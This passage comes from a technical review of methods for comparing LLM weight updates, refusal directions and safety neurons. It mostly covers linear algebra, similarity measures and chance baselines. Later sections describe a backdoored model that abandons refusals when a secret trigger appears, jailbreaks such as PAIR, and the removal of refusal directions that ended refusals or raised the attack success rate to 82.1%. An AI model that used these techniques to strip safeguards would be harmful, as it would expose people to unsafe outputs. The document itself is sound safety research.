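Counting the items that two selections share can miss similarities in what those items do. Suppose one dataset selects a neuron with write vector (3, 4) and another selects a different neuron with write vector (6, 8). The IoU of the two selections is 0, yet both neurons write in the same direction in the residual stream.

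## How can weight changes, activation directions and neurons be compared?

Refusal directions lie in the residual stream, and neurons and aligned weights both act on it, so it is the natural place to compare all three kinds of estimate. Only the weight changes and neurons need to be converted to residual-stream terms first.

### Putting the estimates in the residual stream

If a matrix writes to the residual stream, the left singular vectors of its update are directions in that stream and can be compared with activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these vectors to look for behaviors that fine-tuning has added. For the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix in every layer, they keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each update, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. They then compute the cosine between each direction and the model's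 activations as it runs. A researcher could compare the same vectors with a refusal direction.

For a matrix that reads from the stream, the right singular vectors of its update are the ones to compare with an activation direction. If a refusal direction appears in the stream after layer 15, modules up to that layer must have written it, and later modules can read it. It therefore makes sense to compare the direction with the left singular vectors of earlier updates and the right singular vectors of later ones. Most models also multiply each coordinate of the stream by a learned factor just before a module reads it. A careful comparison multiplies these factors into the matrices before subtracting one matrix from the other.

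The write vectors of a list of MLP neurons span a subspace that contains everything the neurons can add to the residual stream. If the list is long, this subspace can be too large for a useful comparison. The 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues selected in Llama-2 average 625 per layer, and 625 independent vectors span 15% of the dimensions of a 4,096-wide stream. Several thousand neurons per layer could span the whole stream, which would overlap perfectly with any other subspace. It is better to multiply each write vector by its neuron's typical activation, make the results the columns of a matrix, and keep only the left singular vectors with the largest singular values. Query and key neurons don't write to the stream, so one has to use their read vectors instead.

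Neurons and weight changes can also be compared more directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, considers the case where training teaches a group of neurons to push the model in some direction. The weight update should then have a large singular value whose right singular vector has large entries for those neurons and whose left singular vector points in that direction. Suppose a layer has 11,008 neurons and a scoring method marks 100 of them as safety neurons. By chance, those 100 would account for about 0.9% of the squared length of the top right singular vector. If they account for 30%, the neuron scores and the weight change pick out the same neurons.

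Converting to subspaces loses the sign, so a neuron that promotes refusal and one that suppresses it look identical if they write along the same line. It also loses information about when the neurons are active.

### Weighting the update by real inputs

Because an update's strongest directions may matter little on real prompts, one can also weight the update by its inputs, much as ActSVD does with a whole weight matrix. One runs $n$ prompts through the model and collects what the matrix receives as the columns of $X$. The changes in its output are the columns of $\Delta W X$, and the left singular vectors of that product are the eigenvectors of

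$$\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^{\top}, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{n}XX^{\top}$$

The ordinary decomposition is the special case in which $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

The choice can change whether the weight update and the refusal direction appear to agree. Suppose the refusal direction points the same way as (−1.3, 1.6), the output of the small example matrix for the harmful input (0.1, 2). The refusal direction then has a cosine of 0.24 with the top left singular vector, (0.6, 0.8), but a cosine of 1 with the top direction of the weighted update.

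Weighting the estimate by activations on harmful prompts means it no longer comes from weights alone, so some agreement with the refusal direction is built in. It would be best to also report the unweighted estimate and one weighted by activations on harmless prompts.

### From a weight change to an activation change

Suppose alignment changed a single down matrix and nothing else. On a prompt that gives the layer's neurons the activations $m$, the stream just after the layer changes by exactly

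$$\Delta h = \Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i$$

The activation shift is therefore a mixture of the update's left singular vectors. The amount of each vector depends on its singular value and on how strongly the prompt activates the matching right singular vector.

In practice the gate and up matrices change too. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the effect of small changes to first order, which means ignoring products of two small changes. Write $a_g = W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $a_u = W_{\text{up}}h$, and let $\varphi$ be the MLP's nonlinear function and $\varphi'$ its slope, so that $m = \varphi(a_g)\odot a_u$. Fine-tuning then changes the MLP's output by approximately

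$$\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m + W_{\text{down}}\big[\varphi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(\Delta W_{\text{gate}}h) + \varphi(a_g)\odot(\Delta W_{\text{up}}h)\big]$$

If someone leaves the weights alone and adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input, the change is

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\varphi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h) + \varphi(a_g)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\Delta h)\big]$$

The brackets have the same form, but the term $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m$ appears only in the first expression. Matching the brackets exactly also requires one vector $\Delta h$ that satisfies both $W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h = \Delta W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $W_{\text{up}}\Delta h = \Delta W_{\text{up}}h$. In Llama-2-7B, this means 22,016 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which usually have no solution.

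Adding a vector after the layer avoids the problem. For any one prompt, the activation shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' residual streams, so adding it to the base model's stream reproduces the fine-tuned state exactly. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output accounts for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's total output in a small Llama model, which is a good reason to compare estimates in the stream and not at the MLP alone.

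They then trained interventions at this point in the model and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. These interventions compute a different vector for each activation, so the result doesn't show that one fixed direction can replace a weight update. More relevant to locating safety, when they trained a weight update and an activation intervention together, both settled into the same subspace early in training, and an added constraint was needed to keep the two apart.

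Over many layers, the first-order effects add up. If $z_p(x)$ is the input that matrix $p$ receives on prompt $x$, the stream at layer $\ell$ shifts by about

$$\Delta h_\ell(x) \approx \sum_p J_p(x)\,\Delta W_p\, z_p(x)$$

The Jacobian $J_p(x)$ describes how a small change in the output of matrix $p$ affects the stream at layer $\ell$. The full sum also includes earlier token positions, because attention carries their changes forward. The left singular vectors of one update depend only on that $\Delta W_p$, and leave out its inputs, the layers in between and the contributions of other matrices. A low cosine between those vectors and the refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that alignment had nothing to do with that direction.

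Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, applied similar reasoning to a single step of training on a refusal. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a prompt's activation, $J$ the derivative of that activation with respect to all the weights, and $\eta$ the step size, the activation moves by

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

$J^{\top}$ first converts a useful change in the activation into a change in the weights, and $J$ then converts the weight change into the activation change it causes. Labunets measured the actual activation changes in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. At layer 7, the main direction of these changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with typically 0.02 for random directions. Training steps toward a refusal moved activations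 along the refusal direction, and steps toward harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. This links weight changes fairly directly to a refusal direction, but the evidence comes from one small model and single training steps, not a whole course of alignment training.

### First-Order Steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same link to turn a weight update into a steering vector, a vector that someone adds to the stream to change the model's behavior. They treat the strength of the update as a variable:

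$$W(s) = W_{\text{base}} + s\,\Delta W$$

At $s=0$ this is the base model, and at $s=1$ it is the fine-tuned one. The stream at a given layer is then a function of $s$, with the Taylor expansion

$$h(x,s) = h(x,0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0) + r(s)$$

The derivative in the middle term is the steering vector for prompt $x$, and by the chain rule it equals the sum over matrices given above. The steering vector differs between prompts, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. The average is the single vector with the smallest mean squared distance from the vectors for individual prompts.

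The approximation has two sources of error. The first is the remainder $r(s)$, which for a single update satisfies

$$\lVert r(s)\rVert \le \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\,\sup_{0\le t\le s}\left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}(x,t)\right|$$

The second derivatives measure how far the stream's response departs from a straight line. If a coordinate has slope 2 and a second derivative of at most 0.5, the estimated change at $s=1$ is 2 and the error is at most 0.25. The other error comes from averaging over prompts. Kunda and colleagues show that the mean squared distance between the prompts' own vectors and the average is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two of the activations and $Q$ is an upper bound on how fast the steering vector changes from one activation to another. One fixed vector therefore approximates an update poorly when the update's effects differ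 greatly between prompts.

The test of the method used LoRA adapters trained for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, overly sophisticated language). Classifiers checked how often the answers had the requested style, alone or combined with others. The table gives average success rates for the version of the method that also adds correction terms to keep the second derivatives small. The best other method for each model is the strongest of five existing ways to compute or apply a steering intervention.

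| Model | Best other method, one layer | First-order vectors, one layer | First-order vectors, all layers | Weight update itself, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 39.2% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Across the three models, first-order vectors at one layer averaged 46.4%, and the best other method averaged 30.3%. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Qwen. The last two columns are more relevant here because they compare an update with its own translation at the same layers. The translation keeps most of the update's effect in Qwen but only about half in the other two models.

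Differences in means, the kind of estimate behind the refusal direction, averaged 27.4% on these styles. They were computed from the same examples as the adapters, so the gap suggests that vectors derived from weights and from activations are not interchangeable. The two vectors could still point in the same direction and differ only in length.

Kunda and colleagues tested only writing styles, but the same calculation would work for refusal. With the alignment update as $\Delta W$, the derivative's average over harmful prompts minus its average over harmless ones gives, to first order, the change in the refusal direction during alignment. The error could be large, because alignment usually takes far more training than the 100 steps these adapters received. Anyone who has the models from before and after alignment can measure the activation shift directly. The first-order version is a sum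 over matrices, so it also shows how much each matrix contributes.

### Cosines, principal angles and overlap

Once two estimates are in the same space, the simplest way to compare two directions is to take the cosine between them. Researchers usually ignore its sign because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. For a direction and a subspace, the equivalent is the share of the direction's squared length that lies inside the subspace.

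Comparing two subspaces generally requires several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$, where the columns of $Q_A$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace and the columns of $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the other.

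Take two planes in three dimensions, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the axes:

$$A = \mathrm{span}(e_1,\,e_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{span}(e_1,\; e_2\cos 60^\circ + e_3\sin 60^\circ)$$

The planes share the line along $e_1$, and $B$ tilts away from $A$ around it. Multiplying the two bases gives

$$Q_A^{\top}Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

so the principal angles are 0° and 60°.

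Subspace overlap reduces the angles to one number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top}Q_B\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)} = \frac{\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i}{\min(k_A,k_B)}$$

Here $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the dimensions of the subspaces. For the two planes, the overlap is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. Ponkshe and colleagues call this measure mode subspace overlap (MSO). They apply it to the strongest singular vectors of two weight updates, keeping enough vectors to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. They describe the alignment subspace as consisting of right singular vectors, but their formulas use left ones. Comparing their subspaces with activations requires knowing which ones they used.

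Pairs of subspaces can have the same overlap but different geometry. In four or more dimensions, two planes whose principal angles are both about 38° also have an overlap of 0.625, but they share no line. The measure also counts the tenth-strongest direction as much as the strongest. Because it divides by the dimension of the smaller subspace, a single direction inside a 1,000-dimensional subspace gets a perfect score.

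Comparing principal angles can also lead to a different conclusion from comparing averages. Labunets subtracted the mean from both the changes caused by training and the activations on harmful prompts, then measured the principal angles between the remaining variation in each. At layer 15, near the end of the model, changes from refusal training overlapped more with the refusal-related variation than changes from the two control trainings did, on every dataset. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the choice of prompts than on whether the training target was a refusal. The average change at layer 7 still aligned well with the refusal direction, so comparing only the means would show closer agreement than comparing only the angles.

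### What would chance produce?

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. Every pair of basis vectors from two random subspaces contributes that much to the numerator of the overlap, for a total of $k_Ak_B/d$. Dividing by the smaller dimension leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{\max(k_A,k_B)}{d}$$

For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions is therefore $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64.

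| Dimensions compared | Expected overlap in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0002 (typical cosine 0.016) |
| 10 and 10 | 0.0024 |
| 1 and 625 | 0.15 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.50 |

An overlap cannot be interpreted unless the dimensions are known. For example, a small cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical chance value, while an overlap of 0.24 with a 1,000-dimensional subspace is about what chance would produce.

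Even these chance levels are too easy to beat, because nothing in a trained model points in a random direction. Activations are concentrated in relatively few directions. If their covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, two independent activations with mean zero have a typical cosine of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

If all the variance were spread evenly over 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions would be 0.14 instead of 0.016, so two estimates could overlap this much without having anything to do with safety. A better control than random directions is a quantity from the same model, such as the update from training on math problems or the activation contrast between English and French prompts. If the refusal direction overlaps with the math update as much as with the alignment update, the overlap has little to do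 with safety.

### CKA and the role of the data

Principal angles depend only on the subspaces. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models or layers on the same $n$ inputs, one input per row, with the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

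$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity of two sets of activations, which can have different widths. Rotating either set or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image-recognition networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another network. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation. They also proved that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to any two full-rank representations that are at least as wide as the number of examples. Such a measure therefore couldn't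 distinguish between full-rank representations with 4,096 dimensions if it were computed on only a few hundred prompts.

A subspace has no activations of its own, so CKA can compare two subspaces only through data. Let $H$ hold the centered activations of one model, with covariance $S = H^{\top}H/(n-1)$, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the projectors onto the two subspaces. Setting $X = HP$ and $Y = HQ$ turns the numerator into

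$$\lVert QH^{\top}HP\rVert_F^2 = (n-1)^2\,\mathrm{tr}(PSQS)$$

because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. The two factors in the denominator simplify in the same way, and $(n-1)^2$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(PSQS)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(PSPS)\;\mathrm{tr}(QSQS)}}$$

If the activations vary equally in every direction, $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and for subspaces of the same size CKA equals the subspace overlap. Otherwise it depends on the data. Here are the two planes from before with three different sets of variances:

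| Variance along $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_3$ | Numerator | Denominator | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.25 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 10,000 + 0.25 | 10,001 | 0.9999 |
| 1, 100, 100 | 1 + 2,500 | 10,001 | 0.25 |

The planes and their principal angles stay the same throughout. The 60° tilt barely affects CKA when the shared axis has most of the variance, but largely determines it when the shared axis has little. This effect is strong because the CKA formula squares the variances.

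For two single directions $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(a^{\top}Sb)^2}{(a^{\top}Sa)(b^{\top}Sb)}$$

which is the squared correlation between the activations along $a$ and along $b$. Perpendicular directions can therefore score high. Suppose the activations vary independently along two perpendicular axes within each group of prompts, with variance 1. Harmful prompts average 3 on both axes and harmless ones −3. On an equal mixture of the groups, each axis has a variance of 10 and the covariance is 9, so CKA is 0.81. On harmful prompts alone it is 0, the same as the cosine.

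In studies of refusal, any two directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts will correlate on a mixture of the two, so a high CKA shows only that both respond to harmfulness. To find out whether two methods found the same direction, researchers should also compare the directions' cosine similarity and compute CKA separately on harmful and harmless prompts.

### Where CKA misleads

CKA gives high scores to unrelated data when there are more dimensions than examples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use an approximation that, for two random sets with the same number of dimensions $d$ and $n$ examples, simplifies to

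$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

For unrelated random data with 4,096 dimensions, ordinary CKA would be about 0.89 with 500 prompts and still 0.29 with 10,000. For ten-dimensional projections and 500 prompts, it would be only 0.02, so comparing small subspaces largely avoids the problem. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity and found that shuffling the recordings, which destroys any real correspondence, hardly lowered ordinary CKA. A debiased version correctly gave about zero for shuffled and random data.

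Searching for the best match inflates scores further, because two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance values will be well above the average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both problems by shuffling the examples in one set many times and recomputing the reported score each time, including any maximum over layers. It counts only the part of a score above a high percentile of the shuffled results. This correction removed most of the evidence from global measures like CKA that larger vision and language models converge on similar representations. However, shuffling is too lenient a control for projections of a single model's activations, because two projections of the same data are almost always related somehow. Random subspaces that capture the same amount of variance would be a harder test.

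CKA can also understate similarity. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if two large sets of activations are identical except for one example, moving that example far enough brings their CKA close to zero. The same can happen when a whole class moves away from the rest, even if the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margin. If fine-tuning pushed the activations for harmful prompts further from those for harmless ones, a probe for harm would work as well as before, but CKA could fall sharply.

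The opposite error, where CKA misses a change that matters, is probably more dangerous for safety research. Ding and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, found that CKA hardly responds to the removal of low-variance directions, even when a classifier needs them. Suppose activations have variances of 100, 1 and 1 along three axes, and the refusal direction is the third. Removing it leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the old and new activations, so CKA could fail to distinguish a model that refuses from one that has lost the ability.

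Plain cosines between activations have a similar weakness. The large components that all activations share dominate the cosine, so it can stay high even when some features change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 throughout training. When a sparse autoencoder rewrote the same activations as combinations of features, the cosine fell as low as 0.557, because this comparison gives more weight to the features that changed.

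### Measuring each method against itself

Before interpreting a disagreement between methods, one has to know how well each method agrees with itself. Suppose a method's estimate is the true direction plus random error, and let $\rho_A$ be the typical cosine between two of its estimates from separate sets of prompts. Let $\rho_B$ be the same for a second method. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the cosine between one estimate from each method is about

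$$\cos(\hat a,\hat b) \approx \cos(a,b)\,\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the true directions. For example, if refusal directions from different prompts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and the main write directions of safety neurons have one of 0.4, the square root is 0.6. Two methods that were looking for exactly the same direction would then agree only at 0.6. A measured cosine of 0.5 would correspond to an underlying one of 0.83, which is close agreement, while a measured 0.1 would correspond to 0.17, and noise could not explain the difference.

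This check is especially important for neurons because Li and colleagues found low IoU values for some scoring methods. The repeated estimates should come from prompts that differ in source and wording. The two methods should also use different prompts from each other, because using the same prompts would give them the same errors and make their agreement too high.

The similarity measure also needs checking. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA values for vision models were stable across 500 random samples of 10,000 images each, but a version of CKA more sensitive to fine detail needed 30,000 images. Refusal studies often use a few hundred prompts. A stable value can still be biased, because a chance level of 0.89 would be about the same in every sample.

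Repeatability is hardest to establish for weight differences. The difference between two published models comes from a single run of alignment training. Another run with different examples or a different random seed might have changed other directions and made the model refuse just as reliably. Repeating the subtraction can't test this, because it always gives the same answer. Researchers can find out only by aligning several copies of the same base model and comparing the updates.

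## Do the estimates agree when they are compared directly?

No published study appears to have compared weight differences, a refusal direction and a list of safety neurons all from the same chat model. Ponkshe and colleagues examined both weights and activations, but tested each space separately. Other researchers have compared two kinds of estimate at a time, often while studying something else, such as hidden triggers or a model's awareness of being tested. In most of these comparisons, the estimates agreed more than they would by chance, but no two methods gave the same directions.

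### Safety updates and the prompts they respond to

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between weight changes and activations. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each prompt names an operation and the text to perform it on. Whether a prompt was unsafe depended on the combination of the two, just as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". Safety fine-tuning then taught the models to answer unsafe prompts with a null token, which stood in for a refusal.

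Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before this training from the weights after it, mainly for the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. For each of the top 15 right singular vectors, the directions that the update reads from the residual stream, they computed

$$\sigma_i\, v_i^{\top} a$$

where $a$ is the activation that reaches the matrix, scaled to length one. The result measures how strongly the update responds to a prompt through direction $v_i$. The values were close to zero for safe prompts and larger for unsafe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced values much like those of safe prompts, which would explain why the models answered them.

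The update also wrote mostly to output directions that the original matrix did not use. Much of this would happen by chance, because such a matrix typically has four times as many outputs as inputs. It can therefore write to at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random direction would have three quarters of its squared length outside them. Stronger evidence is that the update from ordinary instruction training stayed much closer to the directions already in use.

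Jain and colleagues also found that some neurons had input weights close to the update's strongest right singular vector, and that these neurons responded mainly to unsafe prompts. In these small models, the weight change, the activations on unsafe prompts and a group of neurons therefore agree. But the researchers identified the neurons by their similarity to the singular vector and not by an independent score, so the neurons' agreement with the weights follows from how they were selected.

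Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed the same pattern in the update's output directions. Their activations on safe and unsafe instructions also formed more clearly separated clusters after alignment, especially in deeper layers. The evidence about which inputs the update responds to comes mainly from the synthetic models.

### From refusal training to the refusal direction

Labunets compared weight changes with an actual refusal direction, but only the changes from single training steps. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the main axis of the resulting activation changes had a cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far above chance, but only 31% of the axis's squared length lies along that direction.

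Labunets also measured how concentrated the two sets of activations are, using the stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so a stable rank of 1 means that a single direction accounts for the whole matrix. One matrix contained the activation changes that refusal training produced, and the other contained the activations on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless prompts. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a maximum of 60 for 60 prompts.

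The matching ranks are weaker evidence of agreement than the cosine. Any collection of vectors with a large common average has a stable rank near 1, and the averages of two such collections can be at right angles. In the changes from training, the strongest direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the average change, so the low rank mostly reflects every refusal example pushing the activations the same way.

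One reason the pushes were so similar is that refusals tend to begin with the same word. Labunets proved that the matrix of target first words has a stable rank of

$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. If 16 opening words are equally common, it is 16.

To test whether this matters, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. With more varied openings, the activations on refused prompts had a higher stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction ended fewer refusals. Models may therefore appear to have one refusal direction partly because their training data uses stock phrasing. Weight-based and activation-based estimates would presumably agree more easily in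 a model that begins every refusal the same way.

It is unclear how far the result extends from single steps to a complete alignment update. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), which uses the same first-order link between weights and activations, followed a small transformer as it learned artificial tasks such as copying and sorting. After 100 training steps, the overlap between a task's current main gradient directions and its original ones had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. If refusal training behaves the same way, the strongest directions in the total update from thousands of steps could be ones that do not appear in any single step.

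### What do the strongest weight directions represent?

Zhong and Raghunathan examined the complete updates in three published chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each of the top 20 write directions per matrix, collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines. GPT-5.1 then described what those conversations had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the descriptions for OLMo, 5.4% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama, while "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67%. Other directions concerned math problems, emoji or prompts for image generators.

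These percentages probably understate the role of refusal, because everyday conversations contain few harmful requests and a keyword search misses descriptions that use different words. Still, the strongest changes evidently include many unrelated to refusal. A refusal direction could lie entirely within the span of an update's top 20 directions and still be perpendicular to the strongest one, in which case comparing it with only the strongest would show complete disagreement.

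Zhong and Raghunathan also studied a model poisoned during training to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. They compared a write direction from the layer 4 attention update with a direction from activations. The activation direction was the difference between activations on a request for cheerful words and on one for curse words. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the weight direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, but neither cleanly made the other distinction.

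Both directions matter for safety, because one carries information about harm and the other about whether the model will abandon its refusals. This example was selected from the 40 directions that the method extracts per layer. But when Zhong and Raghunathan monitored all of the directions, they detected every triggered prompt in this model with fewer than 2% false alarms. A monitor that used only the size of the activation shift detected 20% of them at a similar false-alarm rate.

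### Neurons and refusal directions

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared neurons' write vectors with refusal directions in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. They wanted to explain why models refuse more often when they notice a test, not to find safety neurons. They therefore ranked MLP neurons by how much each one's behavior changes when the model's reasoning mentions a possible test.

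For each of the 64 layers, they computed a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. They took the average for prompts the model refused at least 80% of the time and subtracted the average for prompts it answered at least 80% of the time. They therefore grouped prompts by what the model did rather than by whether the request was harmful.

On average, the neurons were hardly more aligned with the direction than chance would predict. In 5,120 dimensions, the absolute cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction averages about 0.011. The average was 0.0152 for the top 1,000 neurons and 0.0120 for random neurons from the same layers. The two groups differed at the extremes. Feng and colleagues called a neuron strongly aligned if its absolute cosine was in the top 0.1% for its layer.

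| Neurons selected | Strongly aligned | Strongly aligned among random neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.10% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.58% | 0.09% | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.43% | 0.09% | 4.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.40% | 0.09% | 4.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.37% | 0.09% | 4.1 |

None of 1,000 random draws contained as large a share of strongly aligned neurons as the selected set at any of the five sizes, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small. Only 111 of the top 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned with the refusal directions, which is roughly 6% of the 1,770 or so such neurons in the whole model. Neurons that a method selects for safety might overlap more, but this study did not test that.

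The effect on behavior was larger than we would expect from the cosines. Feng and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 10,000 neurons with their average values from parts of the reasoning that did not mention a test. Refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 59.7% to 54.0%. When they also restored the MLP's original output along the refusal direction, the rate was 57.3%. Across the neuron counts they tested, restoring this component recovered about half of the lost refusals. The disappearance of statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the lost refusals.

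A few strongly aligned neurons need not be responsible for all of this. The replacement changes the layer's output along the refusal direction $\hat r$ by

$$\sum_j (m_j - a_j)\,(w_j^{\top}\hat r)$$

where $a_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation, $m_j$ the replacement value and $w_j$ the write vector. Suppose 10,000 neurons have write vectors of length one, each with a component of 0.014 along the refusal direction, which is typical of chance, and the replacement changes each activation by 1. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 140. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1.4. A list of neurons can therefore have a large joint effect along a refusal direction even if hardly any of them has an unusual cosine with it, and an average cosine would miss this.

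### Activation shifts and probes

The sharpest disagreement is between two estimates that both come from activations. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training on jailbreaks, mixed with harmless prompts. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear map from each activation before this training to the corresponding activation after it:

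$$x_{\text{after}} \approx Wx_{\text{before}} + b$$

Pan and colleagues call the right singular vectors of $W - I$ the components of the shift, and the first component the dominant direction. In later layers, linear classifiers based on the dominant direction and on a probe vector both predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse. In earlier layers, the probe did better. When Pan and colleagues instead used the best of the first 100 components at each layer, the accuracy came closer to the probe's.

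Choosing the best of 100 components inflates accuracy, but selection alone can't explain the result, because the same search failed to find good predictors among components taken directly from activations, without comparing them before and after training. Yet every component of the shift from before to after training had a cosine near zero with the probe vector.

Removing some of the components changed the model's behavior. Without the dominant direction at layer 25, the model no longer refused any jailbreaks. Without the sixth component at layer 14, it stopped refusing prompts from the PAIR attack but still resisted other attacks. That component responded to words such as "Imagine" together with an instruction to begin the answer agreeably, a common pattern in PAIR prompts. Other components responded to fictional framing or to mentions of ChatGPT. The shift therefore contains parts of the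 refusal mechanism that a single probe vector does not reveal.

Pan and colleagues interpret the low cosines as a sign that the probe vector combines several features, but the cosines could also be low because the probe lies mostly outside the components' span. Adding up the squared cosines would show which is the case. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 100 perpendicular components would account for about 2.4% of the probe's squared length by chance. If each had a cosine of 0.05 with the probe, which could also be called near zero, together they would account for 25%.

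### Steering with weights

Estimates can also be compared by whether they change behavior in the same way. Weight steering adds a multiple of a weight difference to a model's weights, much as activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream. Jain and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the safety update. Values above 1 made models with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their performance on safe prompts. Perin and colleagues later used the same kind of extrapolation in LoX.

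Directions from weights can also steer activations. Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction in the weight difference of a model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful content. Removing this direction from the model's activations and adding a simple prompt prefix raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82.1%. The prefix accounts for some of the increase, but the result suggests that a direction taken only from weights can control the safety behavior that training added.

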